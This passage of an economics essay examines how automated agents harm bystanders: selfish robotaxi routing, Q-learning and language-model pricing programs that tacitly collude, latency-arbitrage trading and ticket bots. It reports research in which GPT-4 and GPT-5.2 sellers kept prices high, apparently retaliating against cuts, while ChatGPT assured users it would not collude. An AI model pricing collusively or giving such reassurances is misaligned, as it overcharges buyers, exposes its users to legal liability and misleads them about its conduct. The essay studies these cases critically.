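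Learning is also harder than the Csömör results may suggest. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared learning algorithms on the street networks of three towns, with automated vehicles making up 40% of traffic. Most of the algorithms failed to beat the routes that human drivers had chosen. The benchmark also measures how much extra travel time builds up while the vehicles are learning, compared with travel times before they arrived. This extra time can exceed any later gain. If each driver's daily trip took ten seconds longer during 10,000 days of training, every driver would lose about 28 hours (own calculation). Nobody loses this time if the training happens in a simulator, but an operator that let its cars learn on public streets would impose part of the delay on everyone else.

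According to the paper, human drivers' travel times rose in all cases, but its results table includes at least one exception. In an Ingolstadt test, human trips averaged 4.21 minutes before and 4.2 minutes afterwards, essentially unchanged.

*URB* is also weak evidence for harm caused by agents that succeed at their task. When vehicles make everyone late by choosing worse routes than the people they replaced, they are failing at the task, and better algorithms might remove the delay. But better algorithms would not help in the two-route town, where a small selfish fleet causes delay by choosing its routes well.

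### A reward that includes other people's delay

In the experiments by Psarou and colleagues, the automated vehicles learned to beat human drivers. On the Ingolstadt map, 1,035 vehicles travel between 306 pairs of starting points and destinations. When 40% of them were automated and selfish, the automated vehicles' trips became 3.74% shorter and the human drivers' trips 1.66% longer. The average across all vehicles fell by 0.50%, so a city that looked only at the average would have recorded an improvement.

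The changes in travel time are also small in absolute terms. If trips lasted about 4.21 minutes, as in the *URB* tests, each human driver's trip became about four seconds longer and each automated vehicle's about nine seconds shorter (own calculation).

Psarou and colleagues then changed the reward from which each vehicle learns. For vehicle i, the new reward is

r = −e − w·m

Here e is the vehicle's own travel time, m is its marginal cost to the other vehicles, and the weight w sets how much that cost counts. To find m, the researchers run the day again without vehicle i, keep everyone else's route and departure time as they were, and add up the differences:

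m = sum over all other vehicles j of (j's travel time with i on the road − j's travel time without i)

The tolls described for route advice are also based on m, but here no one pays. The vehicle learns to avoid routes on which it delays many others. Because m is calculated by comparison with a morning on which the vehicle does not exist, it does not measure the harm caused by automation. A person who gives up her robotaxi may well drive the same trip herself and delay others just as much.

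The vehicle's own time plus its marginal cost equals the town's total travel time with the vehicle minus the total without it. If the others' routes stay fixed, the vehicle's route can't affect the total without it. So with w = 1, any change of route that raises the vehicle's reward lowers the town's total travel time by the same amount.

The best weight in Ingolstadt was much smaller, at 0.1. The table shows the percentage change in travel time from before the automated vehicles arrived. Negative values mean shorter trips, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across three runs. In the last four rows, only some of the automated vehicles receive the social reward, either those with the greatest effect on total traffic or a random selection.

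| Vehicles with the social reward | Human drivers | All automated vehicles | Those with the social reward | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66 ± 0.19 | −3.74 ± 0.75 | – | −0.50 ± 0.41 |
| All | +1.06 ± 0.17 | −3.79 ± 0.71 | −3.79 | −0.88 ± 0.39 |
| 50%, greatest effect | +1.17 ± 0.18 | −3.78 ± 0.72 | −3.51 | −0.81 ± 0.39 |
| 40%, greatest effect | +1.25 ± 0.17 | −3.78 ± 0.73 | −3.30 | −0.76 ± 0.38 |
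| 10%, greatest effect | +1.50 ± 0.19 | −3.78 ± 0.74 | +0.18 | −0.61 ± 0.40 |
| 10%, random | +1.60 ± 0.18 | −3.75 ± 0.72 | −3.45 | −0.54 ± 0.39 |

The social reward removes about a third of the human drivers' loss but still leaves them worse off than before the vehicles arrived. The 0.6-percentage-point reduction is about three times the variation between runs, so it is probably real, though there were only three runs.

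Psarou and colleagues also claim that the vehicles do better when they are social, because their trips became 3.79% shorter instead of 3.74%. The variation between runs is fourteen times that difference, which amounts to about an eighth of a second on a four-minute trip (own calculation). The paper reports the same direction of effect in both cities it tested and across replications, which is some evidence for the claim. But it is safer to conclude only that giving others this much weight did not measurably slow the vehicles. Even that would be useful to a regulator, because an operator would have little reason to resist a rule requiring it.

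Higher weights do make the automated vehicles worse off. When w rises from 0.1 to 0.2, human drivers improve by only another 0.1 percentage points, while the automated vehicles lose 1.3 points and traffic as a whole loses 0.5. Overall traffic is then slightly worse than with selfish vehicles. At 0.5, human drivers do better still, but the automated vehicles and traffic as a whole do even worse. Experiments in the French town of Provins follow a similar pattern, though overall traffic there gets worse only at a weight of 1.

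In theory, the total should not get worse in this way. Having all drivers in the two-route town count their marginal cost with a weight of 0.1 would close 44% of the gap between the user equilibrium and the optimum. A weight of 0.5 would close 94% of it, and a weight of 1 would close all of it (own calculation). The most likely explanation for the Ingolstadt results is that the vehicles fail to learn. The marginal cost is the sum of small changes in about a thousand trips, and in a detailed traffic simulation, removing one car can change who catches a green light several streets away. A larger weight makes this noise a larger part of the reward, while some 400 vehicles are changing their behaviour at once. If this is right, the poor results at high weights come from the learning method and are not a reason to give the effects on other drivers less weight.

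### The few who act socially

Finding the marginal cost of about 414 vehicles on each of 10,000 training days takes more than four million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the social reward only to the vehicles whose routes most affect total travel time. To rank the vehicles, they simulated 800,000 mornings with different combinations of routes and calculated the average total travel time for each of a vehicle's four possible routes. The vehicles for which these averages differ most rank highest. Giving the reward only to the top 40% cuts the number of extra simulations by about 40%, even counting the 800,000 used for the ranking, and keeps 68% of the benefit to human drivers.

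When only the top 10% are social, about 41 cars, those cars lose the whole benefit of being automated. Their trips are 0.18% longer than before automation, while those of the selfish automated vehicles are 4.21% shorter. Human drivers gain little from this, since their loss shrinks only from 1.66% to 1.50%. Taken at face value, the averages imply that the other automated vehicles gain nearly twice as much in total as the human drivers do (own calculation, assuming trips of equal length), though these differences are again well within the variation between runs.

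The 41 passengers presumably differ from the others in where they live, where they work and when they leave home. Someone whose usual trip crosses a busy junction would get the slow route every morning, while a neighbour who works elsewhere would not. An operator could spread the burden by rotating the social role, but the ranking exists because other vehicles are less useful in that role. It could also compensate these passengers with lower fares. If it does neither, they have a good reason to switch to an operator that routes all its vehicles selfishly.

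### What the simulations leave out

The evidence in all four papers comes from simulated drivers, not from measurements of automated fleets on real streets. The simulated drivers in Ingolstadt also stop learning when the automated vehicles arrive, which can exaggerate the harm. In the two-route town, a selfish fleet of 100 delays the other drivers by 14 seconds if they adjust their routes, but would delay them by 21 seconds if they kept to their old habits (own calculation). Fixed habits also rule out the oscillations that Jamróz and colleagues found, because these depend on people reacting.

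Demand is also fixed, so the automated vehicles make the same trips, at the same time of day, as the drivers they replace. Real robotaxis also drive without passengers, on their way to the next customer or to a depot. A comfortable ride may attract people who would otherwise take a train or stay at home, and each of them adds a car to the road. For a small fleet, these extra cars could matter more than the choice of route. In the earlier comparison of baselines, passengers who switched from the train made the other drivers' loss six times as large.

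Finally, large fleets look good in the two-route simulation partly because it has only one operator. If selfish fleets of equal size share all the town's traffic and each coordinates its own cars perfectly, the average trip takes 14.82 minutes with one fleet, 14.92 with two, 15.07 with three, 15.21 with four and 15.71 with ten (own calculation). The average rises because each operator ignores the delay its cars cause to the other fleets. With four or more fleets, traffic is slower than it was when people chose their own routes and made mistakes.

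## Pricing algorithms that avoid competing

Fleet operators that ignore the delay they cause each other make traffic slower. In a market, the same indifference helps the public, because sellers that ignore their rivals' losses keep undercutting them. If the sellers' software stops undercutting, the sellers profit from the higher prices their customers pay.

A model market shows how much. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each of 100 potential customers buys from one of them or buys nothing, following the logit rule that described drivers' choice of road. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

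q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 4 for how strongly customers react to price, and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. Under competition, each seller charges the price that is best for it given the other's price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would maximise their joint profit (own calculation).

| | Competition | Both charge 1.77 | Monopoly |
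|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Customers who buy | 94 | 84 | 73 |
| Profit of each seller | 22.3 | 32.0 | 33.7 |
| Buyers' gain | 71.5 | 45.2 | 32.7 |
| Total | 116.1 | 109.2 | 100.2 |

Monopoly prices leave buyers 38.8 worse off than competitive prices would, and sellers 22.9 better off. The other 15.9 is lost because 21 people who would have bought at the competitive price don't buy.

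The market comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who also introduced an index of how far sellers have moved from competition toward monopoly:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If both sellers charge 1.77, Δ is (32.0 − 22.3)/(33.7 − 22.3), or 0.85. The index measures the sellers' success, not the buyers' loss. It is 0.53 whether both sellers charge 1.63 or 2.20, which is far above the monopoly price, but the buyers' gain is 56.7 at the lower price and only 16.0 at the higher one (own calculation).

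### Agreement, tacit collusion and merely high prices

Sellers can collude explicitly, by agreeing on a high price, or tacitly, when each keeps its price high because the others would respond to a cut with cuts of their own. Prices can also be high without collusion, for instance because sellers have misjudged demand.

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for cases with such rewards and punishments. Others use "algorithmic collusion" whenever learning programs set prices above the competitive level without being designed to. The narrower usage is better here because a high price alone does not show that anyone is cooperating.

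*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates concern about pricing software to about 2015, but the experiment by Calvano and colleagues brought it to wide attention. They tested whether programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices high, and whether they would do so by punishing competitors that cut prices.

### Two programs that learn by trial and error

Each seller in the experiment uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Its program chooses among 15 possible prices using a table. The table has 225 rows, one for each pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the previous period, and 15 columns, one for each price the program can charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price given those previous prices.

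After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new row)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the weight δ on the next period's profits is 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 600, the price earned a profit of 32, and the best estimate in the row that applies next is 640. The new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 640), or 606.

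A program that always picked the price with the highest estimate would never test whether another price was better. The programs therefore start by picking prices at random and do so less often over time. The chance of a random price is still 67% after 100,000 periods and falls to about 2% after a million (own calculation).

The programs start with no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate. Their only inputs are past prices and their own profits. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, ending each one once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

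The average Δ was 0.85, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 with other learning rates and amounts of experimentation. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, though part of this fall may reflect poorer learning, since the table grows to more than 750,000 cells. The biggest obstacle was a rival that entered and left the market at random, which pushed Δ below 0.60.

### What happens after a price cut

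To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single period, then let both return to the pricing strategies they had learned.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 32.3 each. If one cuts its price to 1.61, it earns 35.5 in that period. In the next period, the rival's program lowers its price to about 1.54 on average, and the first seller's program charges roughly the same. Both then earn about 25, so the first seller loses more in one period of retaliation than it gained from the cut (own calculation, using the average reaction in the experiment). Prices usually climb back within five to seven periods. On average, a cut lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

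After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices even further before returning to the old level. This would not happen if prices simply drifted back after any disturbance.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't react to a price cut, priced almost competitively. When the programs gave little weight to the future (a δ of 0.35), the index fell to 0.16. That figure overstates the remaining effect, because the 15 allowed prices don't include the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next allowed price gives an index of about 0.12.

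### Collusion or failed learning

These checks answer a doubt about earlier work. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak reported high prices among Q-learning programs, but prices were even higher when the programs had no memory and so could not have punished anyone. Those programs had probably just failed to learn.

A pricing program may try a low price while its rival is also trying one, earn little, and rarely try that price again. Its estimate of what the price would earn then stays wrong, because it updates the estimate only when it charges that price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested programs that also calculate what their other prices would have earned against the same rival, and these programs priced much more competitively. Abada and Lambin simulated traders in an electricity market and attributed seemingly collusive results to too little exploration rather than to sophisticated strategies.

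In *Artificial collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the program from the 2020 experiment works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One of the main obstacles to collusion is the time the programs need to settle, which was 850,000 periods with typical settings. If a period lasted five minutes, that would be eight years (own calculation), during which a real seller would lose money on random prices and its market would change. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms can train software before they use it. But when they paired each trained program with a new partner, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level.

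Newer programs learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses a method that can set any price, rather than one of 15, and can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about half a year if each period lasts five minutes. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where prices were high without such punishments, a cut would typically have gained the seller only a few hundredths of a percent.

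### Language models as sellers

A large language model is already trained on huge amounts of text, so a seller could let it set prices at once. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests such models in the market described above. In each period, a model receives its production cost, prices and results from up to 100 past periods, and the notes it wrote in the previous period. It then writes new notes and sets a price. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit, with no hint of cooperation, and the two sellers' models cannot exchange messages.

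In 42 runs of 300 periods each, GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price. How much more depended on a few words in the instructions, which either repeated that the model should not undermine profitability or mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to those of a monopolist. Yet when GPT-4 was asked in a separate test whether undercutting sells more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 under both versions.

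Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' notes, some of which contain warnings against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affect prices, they reset the runs to an early period, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. This raised prices by 0.04 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. For comparison, the gap between the competitive and the monopoly price was 0.45. The models also tended to lower or raise their prices when a rival did, which is consistent with punishing cuts and rewarding increases. This tendency was stronger under the instructions that led to higher prices.

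This is weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano and colleagues have, because it relies on correlations in prices and on notes that may not fully explain the model's choices. But the effect on prices persisted when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4 in February 2026, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit of 27.19 gives a Δ of 0.43. The median profit gives 0.60 (own calculation). Two sellers that steadily charged 1.79 would each have earned 32.5, so in some runs the prices must have been too high, too low or too far apart to yield that much. Uncoordinated high prices like these also harm buyers, even though the sellers gain little.

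Telling the model to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion between rational sellers, did not lower prices. In auctions, models that the researchers reminded of the profits from low bids often bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the seller's expense. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested models that choose how much of several products to sell, and found that they divided the products between themselves, which leaves buyers of each product with fewer competing sellers.

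A shopkeeper would struggle to notice any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the reply was that it would not, and that doing so was illegal and unethical. Several shopkeepers could get this reassurance, let it set their prices in good faith, and still end up with prices that they could not legally have agreed on.

### Traders that hold back

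Tacit cooperation can also harm people in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate several speculators that know what an asset is really worth and trade using Q-learning programs. If they all trade aggressively on this knowledge, the price moves toward the true value and little profit remains, so together they earn more by trading cautiously. The programs reach this restraint in two ways.

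When others do little random trading and prices respond weakly to information, the programs learn a price trigger. If the price moves far from what they expect, they all trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profit. This threat keeps them cautious, much as the threat of a price war restrains sellers.

When random trading is heavy, such threats cannot work because the programs cannot distinguish a rival's orders from noise. They still earn more than they would under competition, because their learning is biased. Aggressive trading has very uneven results, so bad luck eventually leads a program to drop it, even though its average profit is good. Dou and colleagues describe the price trigger as artificial intelligence and the learning bias as "artificial stupidity".

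Algorithms that use the price trigger profit mainly from investors who pay little attention to an asset's true value, while those with the learning bias profit mainly from people who trade for unrelated reasons. In both cases, trading becomes more expensive and prices become less informative, which can hurt anyone who relies on those prices.

Calvano and colleagues expected firms to discard programs that clearly fail to optimise, so they worried more about programs that collude competently. Dou and colleagues give a reason to doubt that firms would discard the failing programs. A speculator that installed a better program would take profits from the others, who would then upgrade too, until hardly any profit was left. All of them might therefore do better to keep the simple programs. The argument would be more convincing if speculators in the simulations could choose their software, but they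 all use identical programs.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. He is right that the word suggests a secret deal. It still has some justification for the price trigger, because the programs punish departures from restraint. The learning bias involves no reaction to a rival, so "failed competition" would describe it better, though other investors lose the same amount whichever name is used.

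### High prices without threats

Pricing software can raise prices even when it learns well and doesn't punish rivals. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay study online sellers that can change prices at different speeds. Suppose that in the market above, one seller sets its price once a week and the other uses a program that immediately picks the most profitable reply. The slow seller expects the fast one to answer any price cut with a smaller cut, so it has less reason to lower its price. It charges 1.64 and the fast seller charges 1.54, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 23.7 and the fast one 29.4, while the buyers' gain falls from 71.5 to 60.9 (own calculation).

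The index for this outcome is 0.37, close to the GPT-5.2 sellers' 0.43, even though the fast program would never sacrifice profit to punish a rival. An investigator with only the prices and profits could easily mistake one outcome for the other.

*Algorithmic collusion without threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers. The first uses a program with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that in the long run it earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned, a sensible goal for pricing software. The second seller then looks for the most profitable way to price against that program. Prices end up near the monopoly level even if the second seller can only draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution, which rules out threats because its prices cannot react to the first seller's. Banning programs that punish price cuts would therefore not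 be enough to guarantee competitive prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

All of this evidence comes from simulated markets. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), examines German petrol stations, which began using pricing software widely in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public database, but not what software they use, so the researchers looked for stations that abruptly changed how often they adjusted prices, by how much, and how quickly they reacted to rivals.

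Where two stations competed, margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reports this pattern. In the 2020 working paper, the increase was 28% and began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor.

Better demand forecasts don't easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a station that has no rival or whose rival still sets prices by hand. The year-long delay is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut rivals or with managers gradually changing the programs' settings, and a study of prices can't distinguish between these explanations.

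Stations did not adopt the software at random, so those that did might have raised their margins anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand, since a decision at headquarters should depend less on local conditions. They may still have misidentified some adopters, which would usually make a real effect look smaller, and nobody can check the result against a list of the software's actual customers.

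### Rents and shared software

The other large body of evidence concerns apartments in the United States, where the Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant apartment. Landlords do not have to follow the recommendation. According to the Justice Department, the software relied on non-public information from competing landlords. If so, the landlords did not need to learn to cooperate from each other's prices, because one program could use data from all of them to recommend rents to each.

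*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) combines records of which management companies used pricing software with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. In booms, rents rose more in buildings with the software than in other buildings in the same market, but they also fell more in downturns. Good forecasting would produce this pattern even if every landlord acted alone, and the lower rents in downturns help tenants.

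The researchers tested for coordination by estimating how tenants choose between buildings and comparing actual rents with two models. In one, each landlord maximises its own profit. In the other, landlords that use the software also count one another's profits, as a merged company would. The second model fitted better, and implied that coordination raised rent by about $25 a month per apartment. This figure depends on the model of demand. If software users own buildings that tenants particularly like for reasons missing from the data, part of their higher margin might not come from coordination.

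According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, payments in a settlement between renters and 41 landlords and managers take account of estimated overcharges of 2 to 13%, depending on the local market. For a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month (own calculation), and even the low end is above the academic estimate. No court has ruled on whether the landlords did what the renters allege. In The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), RealPage's lawyer argues that using the private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because rents actually paid are typically lower than advertised ones. This could be true for some buildings or years but false for the market as a whole.

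### Should buyers care why prices are high?

A customer who pays 1.77 instead of the competitive price of 1.47 loses 0.30 whether the sellers agreed on the price, their programs punish undercutting, or the programs are bad at learning. On the counterfactual account, the harm is the difference between what she paid and what she would have paid without the software, which may not be the competitive price. If human managers would have charged 1.60, the software costs her 0.17.

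The cause of high prices affects how long they will last and what would lower them. Better software may correct a learning error that keeps prices high, but it could also make programs more reliable at punishing sellers who cut prices. If prices are high because one seller reacts faster, limiting how often sellers may change prices could help, but it would do little against programs that still retaliate after a week's delay. If sellers use a common adviser that pools their private data, the obvious remedy is to stop the pooling. A regulator that picks the wrong explanation could leave prices high and lose the benefits of software that responds to demand.

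The cause also affects blame. Managers who agree on a price know what they are doing to their customers, but a shopkeeper with a chatbot that sets her prices may not, at least until someone shows her what it does. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department rejected ignorance as a general defence in a May 2026 speech, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

### What the law prohibits

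*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the current legal theory of collusion targets explicit agreements and leaves tacit collusion legal. This distinction matters little to the buyer. According to Calvano and colleagues, one reason for the leniency is that tacit collusion seemed very difficult for people to achieve. Courts would also have trouble ordering a seller to ignore its rivals' prices, because every seller in a competitive market watches them too.

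Prosecutors have more evidence when landlords share pricing software, because each landlord has a contract with the same company and supplies it with data. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. Non-public data used to train its software must be at least a year old, according to The MortgagePoint, and the company may no longer use current private data to recommend rents. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for such data and must not host discussions among them about pricing strategy, according to the Justice Department.

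Critics quoted by Common Dreams call the settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices with public data. The experiments support part of this criticism, since the Q-learning programs learned to collude using only posted prices and their own profits. However, the programs could react to any price cut at once. Rents actually paid are harder to observe than advertised rents, so a landlord who quietly offers a discount may escape notice if nobody shares the figures.

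North Carolina is continuing its own case despite the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of all one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to the renters' $359.9 million settlement with the 41 landlords and managers. About $222 million of that will go to renters, less administrative costs, IBTimes UK reports. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue.

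Two states changed their laws in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The act prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and it prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to rule out that the sellers acted independently.

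New York's law applies only to housing, but it requires less proof of an agreement. It forbids landlords to set rents, knowingly or recklessly, on the recommendation of software that gathers and analyses rents or similar information from several owners. Both states' definitions cover public as well as private data, so they go further in this respect than the federal settlement. The laws would probably still not cover two sellers whose separate programs, bought from different firms, have learned to punish each other's price cuts. The sellers do not share an algorithm under California's definition, and New York's law covers only pooled rental information.

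Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. A firm may still adapt independently to what its rivals do. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by arguing that an algorithm set the price.

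These rules cover software that carries out an agreement or passes messages between competitors. They leave open how to treat programs that learn to avoid competition without any contact between the firms. The Commission has been looking for more evidence. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites the Commission's 2025 call for tenders on modern pricing and the risks of collusion.

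Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators can test a pricing program in a way they can't test a human cartel. They can demand the program, run it in a copy of the market, cut a rival's price, and watch how the program responds. Such a test can reveal that the program has learned to punish price cuts, even if the firm's own staff did not know. But a program that passes may still keep prices high, as the fast seller's does, and a legal rule based on punishment alone would let it continue.

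## Agents that win by speed, volume or bargaining skill

A pricing program can earn more than its rivals by reacting faster, without cooperating with anyone. Many systems have rules that similarly favour whoever arrives first, sends the most requests or bargains best, and people lose out to software that does these things better.

Such a loss can be fair, as it was for the driver who missed the last parking space. It may also be a transfer, in which the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. But contestants spend money trying to win, for example on faster cables or cleverer software, and that spending is wasted if the prize stays the same.

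### Racing for an outdated price

A typical stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers and handles incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share all day. They make their money from the spread, the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a company's shares at €9.99 and to sell up to 1,000 of them at €10.01.

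1. The price of a related investment jumps, and everyone watching it can tell that the share is now worth €10.05.
2. The offer to sell at €10.01 is now out of date, or stale, so the market maker's software sends a message to cancel it.
3. At the same moment, five other fast firms send orders to buy at €10.01.
4. The exchange handles whichever of the six messages arrives first. If it is the cancellation, nobody trades. If it is an order, the buyer pays €40 less than the shares are worth, and the market maker loses €40.

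Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives. The winner has the same information as the others and only has to act on it sooner.

If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses five races out of six, or about €33 per jump on average. If it handles ten ordinary trades of 1,000 shares between jumps, it has to earn an extra €3.33 on each to cover the loss, or a third of a cent per share (own calculation). It does this by widening the spread, which raises trading costs for investors who take no part in the race, such as someone buying shares for her retirement.

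### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show only who won such a race, because failed attempts to trade or cancel an order leave no trace in the list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts. Their sample has 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

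Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms had more than 80% of all wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage works like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, and that eliminating it would lower the market's cost of liquidity (roughly what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%. A saver who buys shares for €10,000 would pay about 50 cents of this tax (own calculation) without noticing. The researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

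The worldwide figure is the weakest of these results, because it extends measurements from one exchange in 2015 to markets with other rules. Budish also helped design the best-known remedy for the races, so he has a stake in finding that they are costly. But the exchange's messages are unusually direct evidence that the races happen and that few firms win them.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that remedy in 2015. They described a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 to 13 milliseconds. They also measured how long traders had to exploit price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in each city. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Firms had spent money to become faster without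 competing the profits away, and it is hard to see who else benefits when prices adjust 90 milliseconds sooner.

In their frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carries out all possible trades at the single price where supply meets demand. This removes most of the value of speed in two ways. First, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, one ten-thousandth of the time (own calculation). Second, when five firms want the same stale offer, the highest bid wins instead of the first. The firms bid each other up to about €10.05, so the market maker gets what the shares are worth and no longer needs the wider spread.

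One objection to replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions is that investors would not know the exact price before they trade. Another is that one exchange can't end the race for speed by itself, because the same shares trade elsewhere and firms would keep racing there. Exchanges also sell fast connections and data feeds, so many would lose income if speed stopped mattering. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading.

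A more basic objection is that automated trading has made markets cheaper for ordinary investors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, one group of shares at a time, which made algorithmic trading easier. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered start to separate the effect of algorithmic trading from other changes in the market. They found that it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies' shares.

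The fastest trading firms send data between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain or snow can interrupt the links. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found that trading costs fell during these interruptions, when the fastest firms lost their advantage.

The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Investors probably pay less than they did when people set prices by hand, but more than they would if firms using the same software did not have to protect themselves from races. A firm that defends latency arbitrage by pointing to narrower spreads is crediting it with the effect of automation as a whole.

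### Tickets and restaurant tables

Concert organisers often price tickets below what buyers would pay and sell them to whoever comes first. This rewards speed, and brokers use bots to fill in order forms faster than any fan can, or to buy through many accounts at once.

Suppose an organiser sells 100 tickets at €50 each to 400 fans, and the most each fan would pay is spread evenly between €50 and €250. If the fans are equally fast, each has a one in four chance of getting a ticket. If brokers get all the tickets, they can resell them at €200, the price at which 100 fans still want one. The table includes the cost of bots only in the last column, where brokers compete by spending more on bots until they have no profit left (own calculation).

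| | Fans buy in random order | One broker buys everything | Brokers race until no profit is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to fans | €50 | €200 | €200 |
| Fans' total gain | €10,000 | €2,500 | €2,500 |
| Brokers' profit | – | €15,000 | €0 |
| Spending on the race | – | – | €15,000 |
| Total gain | €10,000 | €17,500 | €2,500 |

With one broker the total rises, because the tickets go to the fans who will pay most for them. Fans as a group still lose €7,500, and an organiser who kept the price low so that poorer fans could come has failed. If brokers compete for the tickets, they may spend as much on beating each other as a single broker would have earned, which is €15,000. The total is then a quarter of what it was when fans bought in random order. Real cases probably lie between the last two columns.

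In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits and queue order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases under the act in 2021, against three New York brokers. They faced more than $31 million in penalties but had to pay only $3.7 million, because they could not afford the rest.

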